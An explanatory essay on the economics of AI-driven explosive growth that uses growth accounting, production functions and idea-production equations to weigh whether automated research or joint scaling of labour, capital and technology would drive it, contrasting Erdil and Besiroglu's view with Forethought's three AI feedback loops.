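# Research, Capital and Labour in AI-Driven Explosive Growth: What Is Necessary, What Is Sufficient and How to Divide the Credit

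## What explosive growth means and how economists split growth into its sources

Explosive growth is a hypothetical expansion of the world economy at about ten times its present pace, or roughly 30 per cent a year. Some economists and AI researchers expect it once AI systems can do most of the work that people now do, but they agree much less about how it would happen. Some think automated research would drive it, with AI inventing better technology, including better AI, and the rest of the economy growing as a result. Others think research is one input among several, and that factories, power stations, chips and ordinary labour must multiply along with it.

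Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had run Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, and were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them in April 2025 for *AGI is still 30 years away*. Besiroglu said that research and development is necessary but not sufficient, that the same is true of scaling up the economy, and that one can then ask how much each matters relative to the other.

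A factor is necessary if very fast growth cannot happen without it, and sufficient if very fast growth follows from it alone. Besiroglu gave the example of food, which every economy needs but which could never produce a Dyson sphere by itself. A Dyson sphere is an imagined shell of solar collectors around a star, and the speakers used it as shorthand for an enormously advanced economy. A factor can therefore be necessary and still deserve little of the credit for growth. Importance, unlike necessity, comes in degrees, so economists need a way to measure it.

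### Two meanings of very fast growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), counts growth as explosive when the world's real output in a year exceeds 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries, when an economy can grow quickly after a collapse without passing its previous high. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years and is nearly fourteen times larger after a decade. At 3 per cent, output takes 23 years to double and grows by about a third in a decade.

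Hyperbolic growth is a claim about the shape of the path. Suppose output $Y$ obeys

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{c}$$

where $a$ is a constant. If $c = 1$, growth is exponential: the percentage rate never changes. If $c$ is greater than 1, the rate climbs as output climbs, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite number of years. Take $c = 1.5$ and a starting rate of 3 per cent. The first doubling takes about 20 years, the next 14, the one after that 10. Growth passes 30 per cent a year in year 60, and before year 67 the equation puts output at infinity.

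Nobody expects infinite output. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the researchers behind one such model of AI software treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction. The shape of the growth curve still matters because it distinguishes feedback that strengthens over time from feedback that is merely fast. An economy growing at a steady 30 per cent a year is explosive without being hyperbolic, while the economy in the example is hyperbolic from the start but takes 60 years to become explosive. Some cases are mixed, as in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where AI progress accelerates for a time and then settles into fast exponential growth at a pace set by machines.

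Economists do not use the term "explosive growth" consistently. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use it for superexponential growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, whatever its level. A result about explosive growth in this sense is about acceleration, and a further step is needed to establish when, or whether, growth reaches 30 per cent a year.

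### Splitting growth between inputs

Economists describe what an economy can make with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A standard one is

$$Y = A\,K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$$

Here $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, software), $L$ is labour, and $A$ is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. Each exponent is an output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed, so 1 per cent more labour gives 0.6 per cent more output. Doubling labour alone raises output by 52 per cent, doubling capital alone raises it by 32 per cent, and doubling both doubles output.

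From the formula follows the identity behind growth accounting, the practice of splitting measured growth into parts. Writing $g$ for a growth rate,

$$g_Y = g_A + 0.4\,g_K + 0.6\,g_L$$

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 and labour by 1. Capital contributes 1.6 points and labour 0.6. The remaining 0.8 is TFP growth, which economists do not observe directly but calculate by subtraction. In the same example, output per worker grows by 2 per cent and capital per worker by 3. This capital deepening contributes 1.2 of the 2 points, and TFP contributes the other 0.8.

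Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, applied this decomposition to the United States, with a separate term for labour quality, meaning workers' skill and experience. Between the 2010s and the period since 2023, the contribution of capital deepening rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and that of labour quality rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. TFP growth improved only modestly. Sytsma points out that the decomposition is descriptive and cannot show what caused the change.

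The identity shows roughly what explosive growth would require. If capital grows as fast as output, at 30 per cent a year, it contributes 12 points. The other 18 must come from a workforce that also grows by 30 per cent a year, from TFP growth of about 18 per cent, or from a mix of the two. Human populations grow by a few per cent a year at most. US TFP grew by about 0.8 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, according to the official figures in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Erdil and Matthew Barnett.

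Statisticians cannot observe what an extra hour of work adds to national output, so they assume that each input's elasticity equals its share of total costs, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures* handbook explains. A firm in a competitive market hires until the last hour adds as much revenue as it costs in wages. If every firm does this, and if doubling all inputs exactly doubles output (constant returns), cost shares equal elasticities. They can differ if firms have market power or the accounts leave out an input. In the interview Erdil gave labour about 0.6 and capital about 0.3, but with labour at 0.6, constant returns would require 0.4 for capital. One model in the 2023 review uses 0.7 and 0.3. These are round numbers for an economy like that of the United States, and they describe the effect of small changes from its current state.

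### Why a plentiful input may not make up for a scarce one

For large changes, the elasticity of substitution matters more. It measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes alone add no wearable pairs. At the other extreme, the inputs are interchangeable, as a robot and a person would be if each could do everything the other does. The formula above falls in between, with an elasticity of exactly one. The table shows what happens when capital grows a thousandfold and labour stays fixed, in an economy where capital starts with an output elasticity of 0.4.

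| Elasticity of substitution | Output, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 16 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 401 |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, the scarce input limits output. At 0.5, adding capital alone could not raise output by more than about two-thirds. The elasticity in today's economy appears to be below one, or at most equal to it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put it at no more than one, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of US estimates with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

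This bears on whether growth in one input is sufficient for explosive growth. Erdil said that if one input grew and the other stayed fixed, output could not grow indefinitely. That is strictly true when the elasticity is below one. At exactly one, output has no ceiling, but multiplying it by a hundred with capital alone would require a hundred thousand times as much capital, which the economy would have to fund from its own output. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays fixed, output rises by 32 per cent. Saving rises by about as much, but twice as many machines wear out each year, so accumulation slows and eventually stops.

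Labour holds growth back in this way because nobody can manufacture it. A society that grows richer can invest the extra output in more machines, chips and power plants, which makes these reproducible inputs, but it cannot use that output to produce more people. Erdil and Besiroglu regard labour as the only input that is both so important to production and so unresponsive to investment. Their case for explosive growth starts here, since AI that could substitute for workers would allow factories and data centres to supply labour.

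What would happen then depends on returns to scale, meaning how output changes when all inputs double. Economists usually assume constant returns for capital and labour together, because a second identical factory with a second identical workforce should make as much as the first. If both inputs were reproducible, doubled output would pay for doubled inputs, which would double output again, and the economy would grow exponentially at a rate that depends on saving and on the cost of the machines. Ideas raise returns further because two factories can use the same design for a better engine as easily as one can. Jones (2023) calls this property "infinite usability" in the lecture slides *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* and credits it to Paul Romer. Doubling technology along with capital and labour therefore quadruples output.

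Increasing returns of this kind are where hyperbolic growth comes from. Erdil and Besiroglu take an economy in which investment can raise every input, and in which doubling the inputs multiplies output by $2^d$. They derive

$$\frac{dY}{dt} \propto Y^{\,2-1/d}$$

With constant returns, $d$ is 1, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. If output quadruples, $d$ is 2 and the exponent is 1.5, the value that sent output to infinity in year 67 in the earlier example. This simple version assumes that investment can improve technology as easily as it adds machines, but in practice better technology gets harder to find.

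### How research raises technology

The standard equation for that difficulty goes back to a 1995 paper by Chad Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology. $I$ is research effort, which economists measure in researchers or in spending, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) determines how much extra effort raises the growth rate at a given moment. It is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) determines how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

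Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, values chosen for easy arithmetic. Doubling research effort then raises TFP growth by 41 per cent at first. But each doubling of the technology level halves the growth that the same effort yields, so TFP growth would fall towards zero if research effort stayed fixed. To keep TFP growing at 2 per cent a year, research effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year. The ratio of TFP growth to research effort growth is the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, here one half. A permanent 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by $r$ per cent.

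Older theories are special cases of this equation. With $\beta$ at 0 and $\lambda$ at 1, it becomes Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate for ever. With $\beta$ above zero, the model is "semi-endogenous", meaning that research drives growth, but only as long as research effort keeps growing.

Arguments about AI now rely heavily on this equation, often with $A$ standing for the quality of AI software instead of TFP. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a version in which AI does all the research, so better software directly increases the research effort. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and progress accelerates only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, or equivalently if $r$ is above one. The threshold is different for a whole economy, because rising output also pays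 for more research. A weakness of the formula is that diminishing returns can slow progress but never end it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a by-product of the simple power law rather than as evidence about whether technology has limits.

### Formal research and TFP are different things

$A$ includes more than what researchers produce, and much of the disagreement over AI and growth comes from equating the two. Research and development, as accountants define it, is paid and deliberate work to find new knowledge or products. TFP is whatever growth remains after subtracting the contributions of inputs such as capital and labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook lists its sources as including technological change, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to better uses.

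Some of these sources are large. According to Jones, white men made up 94 per cent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 per cent in 2010. He attributes 40 per cent of the growth in US output per person over that half-century, and 20 per cent of the growth in output per worker, to this improved allocation of talent, which involved no laboratory. Another source is learning by doing, the gains that come from making and using a thing. Erdil's example was the solar panel. Besiroglu added that nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 model, which manufacturers reached by alternating between ideas and production over a long period.

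Some of research's contribution to growth is also counted outside TFP. The Bureau treats research and development as a capital asset, like buildings and equipment, so what a firm earns from its own research appears under capital. The Bureau's separate estimates of research's effect on productivity measure only the benefits that spill over to other firms. A statistic for "the contribution of R&D to TFP" therefore leaves out part of what research does for the economy. TFP as a whole also includes a good deal that did not come from research.

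Research is hard to separate from learning by doing, even in a single factory. Patel asked Erdil about process engineers at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. If AI systems took over their jobs and found ways to raise yields, Patel would call that research, but a statistician might well call it learning by doing. Erdil did not choose a label and answered that labour, capital and TFP all have to grow in any case. The label does affect estimates of $r$ for the whole economy, because economists commonly make them by comparing research spending with TFP, as though research had produced all of it. Epoch AI calls that assumption unsupported. If it is wrong, these estimates credit research with gains that came from learning on the shop floor, management and fairer hiring.

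## The case that every input has to grow together

Erdil's reply about the chip engineers sums up a view that Besiroglu and Barnett share. "You need to scale everything at once," he told Patel. All three expect AI to bring explosive growth and research to contribute to it, but they doubt that research would come first and drive growth in the rest of the economy.

Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in AI, with calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power did increase dramatically, but farming, transport, law, finance and the size of cities changed in the same period, and Besiroglu thinks those changes may have mattered as much. In almost every major sector, consumers also got products that had not existed before. The comparison illustrates the view but doesn't settle much, because someone who believes that steam power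 caused the other changes could agree that all of them happened.

### Why inventions need an economy around them

Patel objected that the obvious difference between 1750 and today is technology, so AI systems might simply invent what people would otherwise have invented by 2050. Erdil answered with the example of the light bulb. The idea of heating something until it glows is simple, but Thomas Edison spent a long time testing filaments to find one that lasted and gave off more light and less heat. Even a working bulb was of no use to American homes around 1880 because they had no electricity, so Edison also had to build power stations and run lines to the houses.

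The bulb shows that an invention may need a great deal of capital before anyone can use it. Erdil and Besiroglu also make the stronger claim that the capital often has to exist before anyone can make the invention at all. Erdil's example was the aeroplane. Wings plus thrust is a simple idea, but metal became much easier to work with after smelting improved in the late nineteenth century, which may be why aircraft later became practical. Besiroglu's example was the semiconductor, whose inventors needed suppliers of germanium crystals and a large workforce to help with experiments.

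They needed customers too. Suppose a firm must spend $1 billion to develop a chip and then earns $10 on each one it sells. It has to sell 100 million chips to recover the cost, so it might never start the project in an economy a tenth as large. Patel gave an example from pure science. Wartime work on radio led to radio telescopes, which picked up the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and physicists had that radiation to explain only after it was detected.

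Erdil thinks the world contains too much detail for anyone, however intelligent, to work out by reasoning alone. People also have to observe it, and those in a bigger economy run more experiments and come across more surprises. AI could speed this up, but Erdil thinks it would do so largely by enlarging the economy in which discoveries happen.

In an online discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett explained that the essay claims automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour in general, not that technology matters little. Barnett wrote that technological progress itself depends on infrastructure, tools and supporting workers as well as on research. The essay credits formal research with only about 20 per cent of recent growth in US labour productivity.

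In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett say they expect a "general automation explosion", in which AI takes over a large share of common work before it takes over research completely. They took fourteen tasks from an official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that a system could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease. An AI system that could do all fourteen could also do most ordinary jobs. Even after this explosion, they expect AI to advance science mainly by automating the work around research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments use.

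The fourteen labels are their own guesses, and medical science favours their argument because it involves physical work, such as preparing tissue, that mathematics and programming do not. They also had a language model, GPT-4.5, label the tasks of twelve research occupations, and much of that work also involved physical presence or complicated computer use. This supports the claim about research as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, which takes place mostly on computers.

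### What the inputs do alone and together

Arithmetic makes the case for joint growth more precise. Take the textbook production function, with output elasticities of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, and let TFP triple while capital and labour each rise tenfold:

$$3 \times 10^{0.4} \times 10^{0.6} \approx 3 \times 2.5 \times 4 = 30$$

Tripling TFP alone triples output. Ten times as much capital, with the same workers and technology, multiplies output by 2.5. Ten times as many workers, with the same capital and technology, produce four times as much, so output per worker falls by 60 per cent. Together the three changes multiply output by 30. The separate gains are 2, 1.5 and 3 times the original output, a total of 6.5, while the joint gain is 29 times. More than three-quarters of the joint gain appears only when the inputs rise together, because each one multiplies the effect of the others.

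Capital alone adds least to growth, and a country cannot fix this by saving more. Suppose people save 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of the capital stock wears out each year. The stock stops growing when it equals four years of output, because saving then just covers the wear. If people save 40 per cent, the stock settles at eight years of output. In the textbook function, long-run output is proportional to the ratio of capital to output raised to the power $0.4/0.6$, or two-thirds, so doubling the ratio multiplies output by $2^{2/3}$, or 1.59.

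Doubling the saving rate raises output once, by about 59 per cent. Growth rises by 2 percentage points at first, then returns to its old rate over several decades. The economy ends up with more than three times as much capital but the same number of people to use it. AI would differ because the workforce would expand along with the machines, as Erdil said when comparing it with China's boom.

### How AI would let every input grow with output

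In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that a company such as OpenAI could more than double its output by doubling its chips and staff. The extra chips and staff would be enough to double output, and the added researchers would also find ways to get more out of every chip. A whole economy could do the same if its workforce grew along with its output.

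For most of history, a better harvest fed a larger population, which farmed more land and had more ideas, and those ideas improved the next harvest. Growth models with this feedback loop imply that growth speeds up over time, and the surviving estimates of past output, though poor, show that it did. Then birth rates fell as countries grew richer, which broke the loop. Without it, the same models imply that growth should settle at a rate of the same order as population growth. Besiroglu says this fits the roughly 3 per cent growth of today's leading economies, though their populations have grown more slowly than that.

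AI would restore the feedback loop, because firms could spend their revenue on AI workers for laboratories as well as factories and offices. The argument does not require superhuman intelligence. Besiroglu pointed out that a machine for duplicating people would have the same effect, because all that matters is that money can buy more labour.

Two numbers decide whether the result is accelerating growth. One is the returns to physical inputs, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon): the percentage by which output rises when machines, buildings and workers, including AI workers, all increase by 1 per cent and technology stays the same. The other is the returns to research, $r$. If research effort expands with the rest of the economy, growth accelerates when

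$$\varepsilon + r > 1$$

Erdil and Besiroglu take $r$ to be 0.32, from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With constant returns, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the condition holds. It still holds if scarce land, for example, lowers $\varepsilon$ to 0.9. Doubling the physical inputs then multiplies output by 1.87, and doubling research effort eventually improves technology by 25 per cent, so together they multiply output by 2.3. Growth stops accelerating only if $\varepsilon$ falls below 0.68.

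*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls the forecast "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics", because growth stays finite just below this threshold and output heads for infinity just above it. The margin of 0.32 is wider than "knife-edge" suggests, but it consists entirely of the returns to research. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 and $r$ at zero, an economy of AI workers would grow exponentially without accelerating. So in Erdil and Besiroglu's own model, better technology turns fast growth into accelerating growth, even though the research behind it expands only because output does.

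The condition also doesn't determine how soon explosive growth arrives. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 and $r$ at 0.32, the simple equation for hyperbolic growth has an exponent of about 1.24, and an economy that starts out growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 124 years to reach 30 per cent. For explosive growth to arrive sooner, firms would mainly have to produce AI workers cheaply, since the cost determines how fast the workforce multiplies. Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that the historical support is open to dispute. Some economists attribute past growth to institutions such as law and property rights, and if they are right, a larger workforce might raise growth less than the model implies.

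The tenfold example fits this loop quite well. Output rises thirtyfold, so an economy that keeps spending the same share of output on research can pay for thirty times as much research. With $r$ at 0.32, a thirtyfold rise in research effort eventually multiplies TFP by $30^{0.32}$, or almost exactly 3, so the loop can account for the example's entire tripling of technology.

AI may have a further source of increasing returns that people lack. In *Train once, deploy many* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu begin from the fact that a developer can train one model at great expense and then run as many copies as its computers allow. More computing power therefore helps twice. Running twice as many copies doubles output, and a model that has had more training needs less computing power to do each task. If $T$ is the computing power for training and $I$ the computing power for running copies, output is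 proportional to

$$I \times T^{c}$$

Here $c$ describes the trade-off between training and running computation. When $c$ is 1, ten times as much training computation lets the developer do the same work with a tenth of the running computation. Erdil and Besiroglu put $c$ at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In Epoch AI's worked example, a developer splits its computing power equally between training and running AI, then doubles both. It can then run twice as many copies, each using its share twice as efficiently, so output quadruples. If that output is computer chips that go back into training and running AI, growth becomes hyperbolic.

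Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the argument's limits. Developers can usually trade training against running only over a few factors of ten, although increasing returns survive if both expand together. Further training also eventually stops improving performance on any given task, so the returns last only for some number of doublings. And the example assumes that prices stay the same, but four times as much of one AI service would probably sell for less per unit. Within those limits, the argument describes technology that improves because someone bought more machines, without any new ideas.

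### Whether better technology could do it alone

Erdil told Patel that scaling TFP by itself "doesn't work" any more than scaling labour and capital does, but this doesn't follow from the textbook production function. In that function, multiplying TFP by 30 multiplies output by 30, with the same workers and machines. The full effect is larger because a richer economy saves more. If TFP triples, capital accumulates until output is about six times its original level. Output has no ceiling as TFP grows, so Erdil's claim needs a further premise.

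One possible reason every input would have to grow together is that inputs are poor substitutes for each other, which would sharply limit the value of technology that improved only machines. But a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) would still raise output, because TFP multiplies the output of all the inputs together. Poor substitution can only explain why progress in one part of the economy does little for TFP as a whole.

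The claim therefore has to rest on a different premise, that TFP cannot rise far unless the economy also expands. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this premise throughout the interview, when they talk about suppliers, customers and experiments. Poor substitution still matters within research, because if a laboratory needs both thinkers and equipment, more thinking alone soon stops helping.

The evidence for the premise in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is mostly anecdotal, and some of it fits other explanations. The essay collects cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same aluminium smelting process in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences suggest that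 inventions come soon after their prerequisites, whoever makes them. But they do not show that the prerequisites are factories and customers rather than earlier ideas, which automated research would supply. The essay's AI example is more relevant. Enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, by the essay's estimate, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Erdil offered solar panels as a case of learning by doing. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) divided several decades of falling panel costs among research, learning by doing and economies of scale. Research, public and private, mattered most overall. Economies of scale came close to it after 2001, and learning by doing mattered less, which makes solar panels a poor fit for Erdil's point. But Kavlak and colleagues also found that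 policies to expand the market had lowered costs partly by encouraging firms to do more research, which is the interplay that Besiroglu described.

It is usually hard to tell whether high production lowers costs or low costs attract buyers. The Second World War offers a cleaner test because governments ordered weapons out of need. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used a very large set of wartime data to separate the effect of production experience from technical progress that would have happened anyway, and found that the two were about equally important. Ethan Ilzetzki studied American aircraft production in the same war and found that larger government orders raised TFP on the production line, mainly in plants short of capacity. Managers there improved their methods, contracted work out and reduced absenteeism.

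So productivity responds to the scale of production, sometimes strongly. But none of these studies shows that productivity stalls when production does not expand, and the wartime data suggest that about half of the progress would have happened without expansion.

The cost of research is a better argument for the premise. With $r$ at 0.32, tripling TFP takes about 31 times as much research effort. American firms spend around $1 trillion a year on research, and 31 times that is roughly what the entire US economy produces in a year. An economy that stayed the same size could not pay human researchers to do that much work.

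AI could change that price. If an AI researcher cost a hundredth as much as a person, the country could have 31 times the research effort for less than it spends today. Research also needs laboratories, instruments, test plants and chips, so the premise would then depend on whether inexpensive AI researchers could replace most of these. If they can, TFP could rise a long way in an economy that has barely grown, and Erdil would be wrong. If they cannot, the equipment has to multiply too, along with the industries that make it. Erdil and Barnett expect equipment to be hard to replace, largely because capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other in manufacturing. They say they know of no good estimate of how well one substitutes for the other in AI research.

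### Two models of inputs that feed one another

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a similar conclusion about joint growth by another route. In their model, firms assign each of many tasks to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Doing a task produces data about it, as driving produces data for self-driving cars. The data makes machines more productive at tasks they already do and lets them take over others. Unlike machines, data never wears out, though each additional amount helps less than the one before.

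If the stock of capital stays fixed, automation continues but becomes very slow, with people still doing a long tail of tasks far into the future. Now let firms accumulate capital as well. Once machines do nearly everything, the growth rate of capital is

$$sA - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people save, $A$ is output per unit of capital and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With saving of 30 per cent, wear of 5 per cent and $A$ at 0.5, capital grows by 10 per cent a year. Without new data $A$ stays put, and so does the growth rate. With data, more output raises $A$. When $A$ reaches 1, growth is 25 per cent, the additional output generates still more data, and the model puts output at infinity within a finite time. Farboodi and colleagues describe data and capital as strong complements: each alone gives only finite growth, and together they give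 unbounded growth. The result holds even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, if data has steeply diminishing returns and if capital wears out quickly.

This proof applies to a model that assumes enough data can automate any task and productivity has no upper limit. The restriction to "finite" growth is also weaker than it may sound, since capital alone could keep the economy growing at a steady, possibly high, rate. The model adds a feedback loop to Besiroglu and Erdil's case. Productivity rises purely as a by-product of production, without any separate research. That strengthens their claim that the inputs must expand together for growth to accelerate, but weakens Besiroglu's claim that research is necessary.

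Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger simulation that follows the loop through the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research into AI hardware and software, the resulting computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of that output funds more investment. The model includes the costs of expanding quickly, and users can add a fixed factor such as land. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed it, thought its main contribution was to join a detailed account of AI development to a standard growth model.

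Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, find that with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent a year at roughly 50 to 70 per cent automation. They then added uncertain investors, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. With these additions, growth was 12 per cent a year at 40 per cent automation and still became explosive at around full automation.

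*GATE*'s numbers deserve little trust. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and the recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. Epoch AI warns against reading the results as precise predictions, partly because the model lets AI software replace people in every task without needing robots. The model's omission of TFP growth outside AI matters more for the question of what has to grow. It reaches explosive growth even though the technology of farming, construction and medicine does not improve. That fits Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on automating labour, but it counts against the stricter claim that everything has to scale at once.

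## The case that automated research comes first and sets off the rest

Many of the people who build AI expect it to matter first by doing scientific research. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a large population of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. In January 2026 he thought it would arrive within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September his co-founder Tom Brown was saying that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields within twelve months, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

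Epoch AI collected similar statements from other companies. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI compared AI with the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but thought AI's effect on science might surpass everything else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated AI research itself as the main driver in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated the growth of computing power and software efficiency a few years ahead, to the point where AI could do an AI researcher's job, and expected very rapid progress from there.

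Most of these statements describe what AI could do for people and don't divide future growth between research and everything else. A cure for cancer, for example, would be worth far more to patients than it would add to output. Amodei also expects intelligence to run into limits. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he asks which other factors become scarce once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes, for instance, gains little from more pilots. But he finds it implausible that such limits would leave brilliant machines with little to add, partly because they could direct teams of people to do the physical work. His position is closer to Erdil's than the slogan about geniuses suggests.

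### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI, have worked out the research-first view in more detail. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI:

- In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods and other software, which produce better AI systems.
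- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a maker of chip-printing machines, so that factories turn out better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to running the factories, and so make more chips.

A feedback loop accelerates only if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Suppose a system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and adds a tenth of that output to its inputs, which therefore grow by 1 per cent. If doubling the inputs to 400 only doubles the output to 40, growth stays at 1 per cent. If each doubling of inputs instead quadruples output, growth rises to 2 per cent at 400 units of input and 4 per cent at 800. Forethought extends $r$ from research to all three loops, defining it as the number of times output doubles when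 cumulative inputs double once, and the threshold for acceleration is again one.

The table gives the estimates from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* and a companion note, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025).

| Loop | Main delay | Estimated $r$ | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
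| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 1.2 | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce enough of the new chips | About 4 or somewhat less | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Above 1 | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The last column counts effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software.

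The software figure starts with estimates from past research for four kinds of program, including computer chess and image recognition. These range from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden adjusted upwards because AI research also brings new abilities, and downwards because researchers have limited computing power for experiments. They arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Roughly even odds are reasonable because the central estimate is so close to the threshold.

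For chip technology, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If human thinking made up 60 per cent of those inputs, its share is about three doublings. Better chips also let developers train more capable AI, which might roughly double this estimate, to about six. Forethought then cuts it to around four because the easiest discoveries are made first, and a little further because many experts think the current kind of chip is nearing its physical limits.

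The argument is simpler for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which puts $r$ at one before anyone improves the design. Any improvement raises it. Scarcer raw materials could lower it, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. Chip production gets better odds than chip technology despite a lower $r$, probably because its estimate depends on copying things that already work, while the estimate for chip technology depends on a trend that may be ending.

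When several loops run together, their values of $r$ add up. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed by itself would be 82.5 per cent for the first two and 96.5 per cent for all three. Forethought's lower figures make sense because the loops share risks. Both chip loops would weaken if extra computing power stopped producing more capable AI, and all three would weaken if research needs much besides intelligence.

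Forethought calls these numbers very rough and leaves out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so its overall estimate would be lower. The numbers are for acceleration in AI progress, meaning that each step in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. Explosive growth in economic output would require more than that.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software work first, then chip research and finally chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own work to generate training data. Chip researchers mostly work at other firms, learn much of their craft by apprenticeship and have to test ideas in the physical world. Chip production needs advanced robots, which have improved slowly.

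Even if automated research comes first, software may not account for most of the acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. Software might improve a millionfold or more within months and shorten the delays in everything that follows. It might improve about a thousandfold and then stall, leaving further progress to chips and factories. Or research might begin the process but be too weak to sustain it alone, in which case AI progress would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerate only as robots and factories multiplied. This last outcome looks a good deal like the one that Erdil and Besiroglu expect.

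### How an industrial expansion would follow

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supposes that 10 million AI workers fit three years of software progress into one. Better software has let the same chips run about three times as many AI systems each year, so three years of progress would turn the 10 million into 270 million. The world has about 10 million human scientists. If the AI workers were as productive as these scientists, technology would advance much faster, although laboratories and other bottlenecks would reduce the gain. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that a century of technological progress could take just a few years.

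Mathematics and software could advance quickly because they need little besides computers. In other fields, AI scientists would soon run short of physical labour. 80,000 Hours expects robotics to become the world's most profitable business at that point, and thinks converted car factories might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year.

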